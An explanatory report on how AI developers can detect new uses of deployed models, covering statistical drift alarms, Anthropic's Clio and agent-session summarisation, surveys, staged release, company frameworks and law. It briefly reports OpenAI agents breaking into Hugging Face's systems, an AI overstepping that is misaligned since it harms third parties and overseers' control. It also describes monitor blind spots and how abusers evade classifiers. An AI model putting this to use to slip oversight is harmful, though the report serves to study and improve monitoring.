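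Evidence about one use of a drug also tells us more about its other uses than is the case with an AI model. If gabapentin makes epilepsy patients dizzy, it will probably make people with back pain dizzy too, because the same chemical acts on similar bodies. We can learn very little about a model's advice on medicines from its results on coding questions. Drugs also stay the same for decades, while OpenAI has often replaced ChatGPT's model within months. If it took as long to notice a pattern of harm from a model as it took doctors to notice the harm from fen-phen, the model might no longer be in use.

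The proportional reporting ratio may be the easiest part of drug surveillance to apply to chatbots, since analysts can calculate it without knowing how many people use each product. They would need people to send in reports, and a shared database in which reports about different chatbots used the same terms for harms. The link between fen-phen and heart damage came to light partly because a patient mentioned her diet pills to a surgeon, but a psychiatrist who doesn't ask about chatbots might never learn that a patient uses one.

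## How can a new use be detected?

Doctors found the link between fen-phen and heart disease only after patients had fallen ill. An AI developer has a better chance of noticing a new use early, because it keeps records of what people ask. But the first few hundred conversations involving a new use are hard to find among many millions. The developer can look for them by counting known kinds of use or by using software to group similar conversations. It can also learn from complaints and surveys, which sometimes reveal uses that never appear in its records.

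### Counting known categories

The simplest design starts with a fixed list of categories. Each week, a classifier sorts a sample of conversations into the list, and the developer compares the shares with those at the time of the safety test. Banks make the same kind of comparison to check whether this year's loan applicants still resemble the people on whose records they built a credit score. They often use the population stability index (PSI):

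PSI = Σ (q − p) · ln(q/p)

Here p is a category's share at the time of the test, q is its share now, and ln is the natural logarithm. The index is 0 if no share has changed. By a common rule of thumb, a value above 0.1 deserves a closer look.

In the invented example of an assistant for questions, writing and coding, coding grew from 5% of use to 25% while question answering fell from 70% to 50%. The index for that change is 0.39, well above the alarm level. If a new use instead grew from 0.01% to 0.1%, it would add (0.001 − 0.0001) × ln 10, or about 0.002, to the index, and the other categories would add almost nothing. The new use would have to reach about 1.9% of the total before the index passed 0.1.

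The smaller change may still matter more. If the new use failed 1 time in 100, its growth would add about 0.9 failures per 100,000 uses, compared with 0.6 for the growth of coding. Yet the index is almost 190 times as high for coding, because the formula includes shares but not failure rates. The index is also undefined for a category that had no share at the time of the test, because the formula divides by zero. Analysts usually replace the zero with a small number, and the result depends on the number they choose.

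A developer can detect smaller changes by tracking each category separately with a cumulative-sum alarm, or CUSUM. It keeps a running total, S, of how far the category has exceeded its expected size:

new S = max(0, old S + x − m − k)

In this formula, x is the week's count, m is the expected count and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The alarm goes off when S passes a limit, h. Suppose a category normally receives 100 conversations in a weekly sample of a million, and chance typically moves the count by about 10. With k = 5 and h = 50, a lasting rise to 110 conversations would set off the alarm after about ten weeks on average. An alarm that went off only when a single week's count exceeded 130 would take around 35 weeks.

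Tracking many categories produces many false alarms. If each category's alarm went off by mistake once in 500 weeks, a developer with 1,000 categories would get about two false alarms a week. Dolin and colleagues recommend statistical methods that limit the proportion of alarms that are false when many monitors run at once.

Even a correct alarm may be caused by a harmless change. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a review of 94 studies of monitoring for machine-learning systems, gives the example of a website whose logs suddenly record fewer visits from young people. The cause could be an advertising campaign aimed at older shoppers, a competitor's sale or a fault in the site's own data, and the alarm would look the same in each case. Engineers need other records, such as campaign dates and error logs, to identify the cause. Similarly, a chatbot developer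 would need to check a jump in tax questions against the filing deadline, and a jump in agentic use against its own product launches.

### The "other" category

A fixed list of categories should include an "other" category for conversations that fit nowhere else, because its growth can be the first sign of a new use. Suppose "other" normally receives 2% of a weekly sample of a million, or 20,000 conversations. This count would typically vary by about 140 by chance. A new use that made up 0.1% of the sample could add 1,000, which would stand out. The developer would then have to examine these conversations to find out what people were doing. The Good–Turing estimate uses the number of categories that appear only once, and a rise in that number could give a similar warning.

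Growth in the unclassified category can reveal a new use only if the classifier can leave odd conversations unclassified instead of always choosing the closest match. The category can also grow for other reasons, for example if many new users write in a language that the classifier handles poorly.

### Grouping conversations without a list

Anthropic built Clio to find uses that nobody had listed. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe how a model first summarises each conversation in at most two sentences, leaving out names and other private details. Another program then converts each summary into a list of 768 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings have similar numbers.

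An algorithm called k-means then sorts the summaries into k groups. It starts with k centre points, assigns every summary to the nearest one, moves each point to the middle of its group, and repeats these last two steps until the groups stop changing. Claude names each group after reading 50 summaries from inside it and 50 from just outside, so that the name reflects what sets the group apart. Claude also arranges the groups into a hierarchy, with a few dozen broad categories at the top. Analysts can view the groups on a map, coloured by size or growth rate. Tamkin and colleagues estimated the cost at about $49 for 100,000 conversations, so a weekly sample of a million would cost about $490.

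Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) lists some perhaps surprising uses that its system found, including dream interpretation, crossword hints, disaster preparedness and counting the r's in "strawberry". Most of these are harmless, but a developer might well want to test a model's advice on what to do in a flood.

Clio also found abuse that checking individual conversations would have missed. In late September 2024, it revealed a network of automated accounts using Claude to produce keywords for search-engine spam. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but many accounts were asking for the same thing. This is the best evidence for Clio's design, since Anthropic's staff did not need to know about the scheme in advance.

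In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a desktop computer. It ran Clio on conversations that used this ability to look for harms that its tests had missed. The results helped Anthropic refine its safeguards and act against some accounts. But Tamkin and colleagues don't name any new use or harm that Clio found in these conversations, so it is hard to tell how much Clio added to the tests.

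Clio can also show where older safeguards fail. Anthropic's safety classifiers often missed sexually explicit content when the user asked to have it translated. They flagged only 31% of the conversations in one group that involved unrestricted role-play with sensitive themes. They also wrongly flagged conversations about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters.

### How accurate is Clio?

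Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations they had generated on 20 broad topics in 15 languages. Clio matched 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set about harmful topics, it matched 84% correctly.

These figures show that Clio can measure the shares of common, known topics, but they are little evidence that it can find new uses. The researchers gave Clio the 20 topics for the final sorting step, and each topic had almost a thousand conversations on average. A harder test would check whether Clio can find ten conversations about an unlisted topic among a million others.

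The researchers also ran Clio on the same conversations without giving it the topics. Most of the categories were sensible, but many questions about geopolitics were placed in a category that combined complex topics with technology problems. A new use could easily end up in a mixed category like that, and analysts who looked only at the top of the hierarchy would then miss it, even if it had its own group further down.

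Staff also checked Clio's work on real conversations. They found that 96% of 200 summaries were accurate and that about 3% of the conversations in each group did not clearly belong there. The summaries' most common fault was leaving out some of the requests in long conversations about several topics. These omissions may matter more than the 96% suggests, because people may well first try a new use as a side request in a conversation about something else.

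Another weakness of k-means is that it puts every conversation into a group. If only ten people ask about controlling an oven, it will probably put their conversations in a larger group about kitchens or home electronics. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio may group rare topics badly and is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. Clio also cannot prove that a use does not exist.

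### What privacy costs

A description of a very small group could reveal who is in it, so Clio discards groups with too few conversations or accounts. This rule and the instructions to leave out private details seem to protect privacy well. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, an automated check found private information in about 10% of the originals, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the group descriptions. Anthropic has not published its minimum group size. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which examines how private information might leak from such systems, gives 50 conversations as an example.

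The minimum group size also delays the discovery of new uses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer samples a million conversations a week and hides groups of fewer than 1,000. A new use starts at 0.001% of the sample, or ten conversations a week, and doubles every four weeks. It has to grow a hundredfold to become visible, which takes about 6.6 doublings, or 27 weeks. If the sample is 1% of all traffic, people will have had about 560,000 of these conversations by then.

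| Weekly sample | Smallest visible group | Weeks until the use appears |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,000 | 27 |
| 1 million | 500 | 23 |
| 1 million | 50 | 10 |
| 10 million | 1,000 | 14 |

Halving the minimum saves only four weeks. Sampling ten times as many conversations saves 13 weeks, and analysts still never see a description of fewer than 1,000 conversations. The larger sample would cost about $4,900 a week at Clio's 2024 prices, which a large developer could easily afford. The developer would also have to increase the number of groups, or the new use would remain part of a larger group.

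Anthropic removes the minimum when it uses Clio for safety investigations, and lets only a few authorised staff see the results. These staff could find a new use long before it appeared in published research, but only if Clio placed the use in a group of its own. Anthropic keeps the number of groups secret because abusers could use it to work out how much activity would go unnoticed.

### Summarising whole agent sessions

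With agents, a series of steps can be harmful even when each step is harmless on its own. For example, a click on a web page might be part of a test of the page or of a "click farm" that defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic looks for such patterns.

A model first summarizes each interaction, which can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, in a few hundred tokens that describe what the user wanted and what happened. It then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. In the report, the model cites specific interactions as examples and rates how harmful the use appears. Staff review the reports with worrying ratings. If they agree with a report, they check the examples and a random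 selection of the user's other interactions.

The model's instructions describe known harms but also tell it to flag anything else that is clearly harmful. This let it catch attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which the instructions did not specifically cover. The example shows that the system can find an unlisted harm, but not how often it does. Sumers and colleagues measured how well the model's ratings matched those of human reviewers, but did not publish the results. Harmful sessions that the model misses may never reach a reviewer.

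Staff judged 96% of the individual summaries accurate enough to assess harm and 98% complete enough. If 2% leave out something important, a report based on 300 interactions will include about six incomplete summaries. These gaps are unlikely to hide a click farm, which repeats the same action thousands of times, but they could hide a single dangerous purchase.

The system also looks for harm rather than novelty, so it would probably not flag somebody who used an agent to preheat an oven, even if nobody had ever tested the agent with household appliances. A developer could fix this by having each summary list the tools and outside systems that the agent used. The first summary to list an oven or a bank account would be a sign of a new use, whether or not anything had gone wrong.

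### Complaints, interviews and surveys

Reports from the public can reveal uses that a developer has no records of, such as those on private computers. Staff can sort complaints, support requests and news stories by what the person was doing and what went wrong. But there is usually nothing to report until someone has been harmed. If a use causes harm one time in 1,000 and one in 100 of the people affected complains, the developer will receive about one complaint per 100,000 uses. With enough complaints, it could calculate the reporting ratios that drug regulators use.

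*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-4), collects the difficulties that practitioners face. It draws on three workshops with more than 200 participants and a review of 87 papers. Participants said that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, and that it is still unclear where to report a model's bad behaviour. One expected most users to ignore pop-up surveys and only unhappy ones to respond. The report also cites a concern that some harms affect thousands of people so slightly that nobody can observe them in any one person. A small increase in loneliness might be an example.

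The report gives the views of people who work on monitoring and does not measure how common each problem is. Still, these views suggest that a developer should not rely on complaints to discover new uses.

A developer can also ask people directly about new uses. Anthropic has surveyed 81,000 Claude users about their economic concerns and launched a monthly survey through a tool called Anthropic Interviewer. In such a survey, a developer could ask what people had used AI for that month for the first time, including with other companies' products. The developer could also ask why, which conversation records often don't show.

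Surveys are less useful for finding rare uses. If one person in 10,000 has taken up a new use, a random sample of 81,000 people should include only about eight of them. Interviews with people in unusual jobs or circumstances might find the use sooner, but they could not show how common it is.

### Indicators tied to a safety case

The designs so far are meant to detect change in general. A developer can also monitor the specific assumptions behind its claim that a system is safe. UL 4600, an American safety standard for self-driving vehicles, calls for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe. It also calls for safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether the claims in the argument still hold once the vehicle is in use. If a safety case claims that a car will rarely fail to detect a pedestrian, the company should count the failures,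 including those that don't cause an accident, because too many would show that the claim was wrong.

An AI developer could do the same for the assumptions behind its tests. The limits in this table are invented.

| Assumption | Indicator | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| The tests covered the tools people use | Share of sessions with an untested tool | 0.1% |
| The tests covered long conversations | Share of conversations longer than any in the tests | 1% |
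| People supervise the agent | Median number of agent steps between human messages | The highest number in the tests |
| The tests resemble current use | Share of conversations unlike any in the tests | 0.5% |

For the last indicator, the developer could convert each conversation into numbers, as Clio does, and measure its distance from the nearest test conversation. Leest and colleagues describe related methods that flag inputs far outside a model's training data.

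An advantage of this design is that the limits come from what the developer tested, whereas the PSI's 0.1 is only a convention. The first three indicators also need only a record of tools, lengths and timings, so the developer could calculate them without analysing what people wrote. But indicators can only reveal a problem with an assumption that somebody wrote down. For instance, the growth of personal advice in ChatGPT before the GPT-4o update required no new tool, so an indicator for untested tools would not have detected it.

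### Blind spots

Business traffic may be the largest gap in what developers can detect. Tamkin and colleagues left all business customers out of their published results. Anthropic's safety investigations with Clio include some traffic from its programming interface, but exclude certain trusted organisations whose zero-retention agreements prevent Anthropic from keeping their data. If businesses adopt new kinds of agentic work before consumers do, a developer that relies on consumer chats will detect those uses late.

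Rao, Keller and colleagues report that promises to protect business customers' privacy can stop developers from sharing information about use. A developer may not know how a customer uses its model unless the customer monitors that use and passes on the results. Even the customer may struggle to monitor it, because the records of a single task can be scattered across many systems. Customers could perhaps count their own uses and share only the totals, which would reveal much less than the conversations.

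Many people also use several AI systems. Workshop participants mentioned employees who have an approved AI tool but take some questions to a personal account. The employer doesn't see those questions, and the developer may not be able to tell that they are about work. Someone could plan a fraud with one chatbot, write the messages with another and build the website with a third, and each developer would see only a part that looks ordinary. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio could fail to detect misuse spread across several models.

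Some people hide what they are doing. Clio makes this harder because it groups requests by meaning, and several of the abuse networks it found had varied their prompts enough to evade a simple search for matching text. But it cannot detect a convincing lie. If a scammer says a message is for a novel, Clio may group the request with fiction. As with threat intelligence reports, the people a developer catches are likely to be less careful than those it misses.

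Classifiers also become less accurate as use changes. One trained on last year's conversations may misclassify conversations that include new slang, products or news. If the developer keeps testing it on the same old examples, its score will stay the same while its accuracy on current conversations falls. People therefore need to label a fresh random sample from time to time, but the workshop participants said that reliable labelled data are scarce.

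A good average on that fresh sample can still be misleading. A classifier could be right 95% of the time overall and still be wrong about every conversation in a new use that makes up 0.1% of the total. The developer would have to separately check the conversations that the classifier was least certain about or that looked least like its training examples.

### How long does detection take?

Developers have published very little about how long new uses go unnoticed. Neither Tamkin and colleagues nor Sumers and colleagues report a delay for anything their systems found. Anthropic gives the date it discovered the spam network, for example, but not the date the network started. OpenAI recognised that its GPT-4o update was misbehaving within about three days, but it had just released the update, and the immediate problem was a change in the model. A new use can start at any time, without a release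 to prompt developers to look for it.

The delay also depends on how often the results are reviewed. If a developer reviewed its groups only every 13 weeks, the use that took 27 weeks to become visible could go unnoticed for almost 40 weeks. Participants in the NIST workshops had not settled how often to monitor, and one asked whether "continuous" monitoring really means continuous.

Developers could measure the delay in detecting a new use by testing their methods on uses they already know about. Anthropic knows that people began to plan holidays and recover photos with Claude Code. It could remove these uses from its lists, run its detection methods on the old records in date order, and see in which week the methods would have detected each use. This would only be possible for records it had kept.

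The developer could also add artificial conversations about an invented use to the weekly sample without telling the analysts. It could start with ten and double the number every four weeks until an analyst noticed. It would need to repeat this with several invented uses, since an agent that controls ovens would probably stand out much sooner than a slightly different kind of personal advice.

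## What should happen once a change in use is found?

When a developer detects a new use, it learns roughly what share of traffic the use takes (w), but not how often that use goes wrong (r). A re-test can measure r. Meanwhile, the developer has to decide whether to let the use continue, and it has several ways to limit the harm.

| Response | Effect | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Re-test | Measures r | Realistic examples of the use and a definition of failure |
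| Restrict or redesign the feature | Lowers r, w or both | A part of the product that the developer can change separately |
| Change the usage rules | Lowers w or r if people comply | A way to notice violations |
| Release in stages | Slows the growth of w | Control over who gets access |
| Withdraw the model | Reduces w to zero | Control of every copy, and something for users to go back to |

### Acting before the failure rate is known

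Suppose a new use comes up in 20,000 conversations a day, and a full re-test takes 30 days. If the model fails in 1 of every 100 of these conversations, there will be about 6,000 failures before the results arrive. If it fails in 1 of every 100,000, there will be about six. A short test can help tell these cases apart, because 300 test conversations have a 95% chance of showing at least one failure at the higher rate. If the possible failure is fatal and a temporary restriction would do little harm, the developer should probably restrict the use even before the short test.

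The test has to resemble what people do. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a long-running model after failures that its earlier tests had missed. The company built new tests from those failures and then restored limited access. Tests built from known failures show developers what to fix, but the model fails more often on them than in ordinary use. To estimate r, the developer also needs a random sample of the new use.

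Restricting one feature leaves the rest of the product available. If people have started letting an agent pay invoices, the developer could require the user to approve each payment. The developer would then have to check that this restriction works better than OpenAI's limits on the length of GPT-3's output did.

Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's new usage policy, effective from 12 November 2026, adds controls for when Claude takes physical actions autonomously. According to the newspaper's *AI has feelings?*, a qualified person must watch these actions and stop them if necessary. In high-risk uses in health, law and finance, a person must have the authority to review and change Claude's recommendations.

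A hospital or bank could assign staff to do this, but the rules would probably change little for someone at home who asks Claude about a medicine. Anthropic also may not be able to tell whether anyone is watching a machine that Claude controls.

Withdrawing a model works best when an earlier version is available, as it was when OpenAI restored the previous GPT-4o in about a day. But withdrawal affects every use, so if the new use makes up 5% of traffic, people lose the model for the other 95% too. The earlier version may also fail just as often in the new use, since the problem came from a new use rather than a new model.

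### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer offers a model or feature to a small group, checks the results and then gives more people access. This keeps a new stratum's share of use small while the developer learns its failure rate.

The rule of three gives some idea of how fast access can grow. If the developer checks all n uses in one stage and finds no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. If the next stage has g times as many uses, the expected number of failures at that upper limit is

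g·n × 3/n = 3g

Growing use tenfold risks about 30 failures in the next stage, while doubling it risks about 6, whether the last stage had a thousand uses or a million. But getting from 1,000 uses to about a million takes ten doublings, compared with three tenfold increases. If each step takes two weeks, that is twenty weeks instead of six. A developer might accept the risk of 30 failures if each is an invented quotation, but not if each is a person losing their family photos.

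These limits apply only if the developer checks every use. If it checks 1,000 uses out of a million and finds no failures, the upper limit is 3 in 1,000, and a tenfold increase in use could bring up to 30,000 failures. The limits also hold only if later users resemble earlier ones and any harm appears before the stage ends. In a two-week stage, a developer could easily miss the attachment to a chatbot that Kirk and colleagues found over a month.

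OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages for a new model: research, internal use by employees and external release. The company requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. These reviews can delay a new model, but not a new use of a model that has already been released. The growth of personal advice in ChatGPT did not depend on a particular feature that OpenAI could have released more slowly. For a use like that, the developer would have to recognise the relevant conversations and treat them differently, for example by sending them to a more cautious model.

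Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, warns that gradual rollouts may expose the public to harmful behaviour before developers have fully dealt with it (Fortune, 2025). This is a weaker objection to gradual rollouts when only real use can reveal the problem, because releasing to everyone at once would expose more people.

### What the companies have committed to

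Anthropic and OpenAI each have a framework for managing the most serious risks, and each framework sets out when the company will assess a model. The table compares version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) with version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| Event | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Release of a significantly more capable model | New risk analysis | New assessment |
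| Major new features for an existing model | Not named as a trigger | New assessment if the old one no longer reasonably applies |
| Evidence that safeguards are not working | Effectiveness discussed in the next regular report | Review of the safeguards |
| Passage of time | Report every three to six months | Periodic review of the risk categories |
| Customers find a new use | Not named as a trigger | Not named as a trigger |

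OpenAI's triggers for a new assessment apply only if the model has a plausible chance of reaching a dangerous level of capability that existing safeguards do not address. If that condition is met, giving an existing model access to people's files could require a new assessment, but a customer connecting an existing agent to an oven would be very unlikely to lead to one.

Anthropic's policy gives use a larger role than the table suggests. One of its "capability or usage" thresholds covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that are capable of serious sabotage. A model could cross that threshold because a government department gave it more access, even if its parameters stayed the same. But Anthropic has not committed to a new assessment as soon as this happens outside the company. Its regular reports must include any model it uses internally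 for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

Those regular reports could also reveal a new use, but slowly. Each one covers the situation as of a date up to 30 days before publication, and the next may come six months later. A use that began just after the date one report covers could go unreported for seven months. If it doubled every month, it would be 128 times as common by then.

Both frameworks also cover only the gravest harms. OpenAI's sets the threshold at the death or serious injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy, so a gradual increase in loneliness would probably not qualify even if it affected millions of users. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would instead restrict political uses through its terms of service and monitor how people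 used its models after release. This monitoring could reveal a change in use, but the framework doesn't specify how large a change would require a new test.

New evidence about capability has also prompted reassessment in practice. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that further tests had led it to place its Astra model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI had already begun to rewrite its safety framework after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It could add a trigger for changes in use to the new version.

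Even the existing triggers leave the companies a lot of discretion. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, objects that OpenAI generally does not specify how confident it must be that its safeguards work. Anthropic publishes goals for improving its safeguards, but GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company does not treat these goals as hard commitments.

### What the law requires

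The EU's AI Act deals with changes of use more directly, because many of the duties it imposes depend on what a system is for. A system's "intended purpose" is the use its provider specifies in instructions, marketing and technical documents. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use outside that purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must consider the risks of both.

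Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, an organisation that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. An employer that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants could therefore become a provider, even if it does none of the further training that matters under the rules for modified models. But the Act does not treat someone who uses a chatbot for private purposes as a deployer. If millions of people gradually start asking ChatGPT about their medicines, their questions alone do not change its intended purpose, and Article 25 may not apply to anyone.

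Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime, and to check that they still comply with the Act. A provider could discover a new use this way. But in 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems, so providers do not yet have to meet them.

Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, and they can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Under the Code, developers of models with systemic risk should monitor them after release and update their risk assessment if the reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold. A change in use could undermine those reasons even if the model stays the same. The Code therefore suits usage drift better than either company's framework, although it too covers only large-scale risks.

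California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on new or substantially modified models and notify the state of critical safety incidents. A change in use does not by itself trigger these duties, so a developer might have nothing to report until the new use causes such an incident. OpenAI (2026) has published a document explaining how its practices align with the California law and the EU's Code.

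Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a law that would also focus on new models. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the law would require companies to assess risks before training new frontier models or using them internally, and would let regulators block a release. Adding a duty to reassess after a specified change in use would also cover the period after release.

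### Cost and privacy

Monitoring can be expensive. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. That system checks models for dangerous behaviour, which requires much closer attention than counting types of use. By contrast, at Clio's 2024 prices, Anthropic could group a million conversations every week for about $25,000 a year.

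Re-testing probably takes more work, especially if experts have to judge the answers. If a clinician took ten minutes to grade each conversation, 3,000 conversations would take 500 hours. Testing more often can also make each test less thorough. Anthropic once required a comprehensive assessment every three months, but extended the interval to six because teams were spending their time on frequent evaluations instead of more thorough ones. Re-testing only when use changes could reduce this problem, because the developer would need to test only the new stratum.

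Re-testing a model may also require more private information than detecting the change in use. A description of a group of conversations can show a developer that people are asking about a rare illness, but the developer needs realistic conversations to test the model's answers. It could use conversations from people who consent, but they may ask different questions from other users. Artificial conversations avoid the privacy problem but may leave out the details that make the model fail. For a sensitive use, the developer could start with artificial conversations and ask a few volunteers whether the conversations are realistic.

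### Over-restriction

A developer that blocked every untested use would block many good ones, just as a ban on off-label prescribing would leave some patients without treatment. The overall failure rate, R, does not include the help people lose when a model refuses, unless the assessor counts unnecessary refusals as failures and measures them separately.

Restrictions can also drive people to systems that the developer cannot monitor. If half the people who used ChatGPT for some purpose moved to a model on their own computers, OpenAI would see the use fall by half, even if as many people were being harmed as before. This is a reason to restrict the dangerous part of a use instead of the whole topic. For example, a chatbot could refuse to recommend a dose but still explain what a medicine is for. Under OpenAI's framework, safety advisers similarly aim for measures that are as targeted and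 non-disruptive as possible.

### Weak incentives to look

A developer that does not look for new uses avoids having to test them or restrict a popular feature. Competition strengthens the incentive not to look. Anthropic argues that if one company paused to improve its safety measures while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. The same could happen on a smaller scale if one company restricted a risky but popular use and its customers moved to a rival.

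California alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI has since given four outside organisations access to its internal models and systems. ITPro reports that they will examine how the models behave and whether OpenAI's safeguards and tests are adequate. None has the specific task of checking whether customers have started to use the models differently.

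Developers could make such a check possible by publishing both the conditions under which each safety result remains valid and regular figures on the relevant types of use. An outside assessor with access to the records could verify those figures. Regulators could go further and require a developer to restrict a feature if it had no recent evidence that the conditions still held, much as an airliner may not fly past its limit of validity without new evidence. The developer would then have a commercial reason to check for new uses, because it might otherwise have to restrict the feature.
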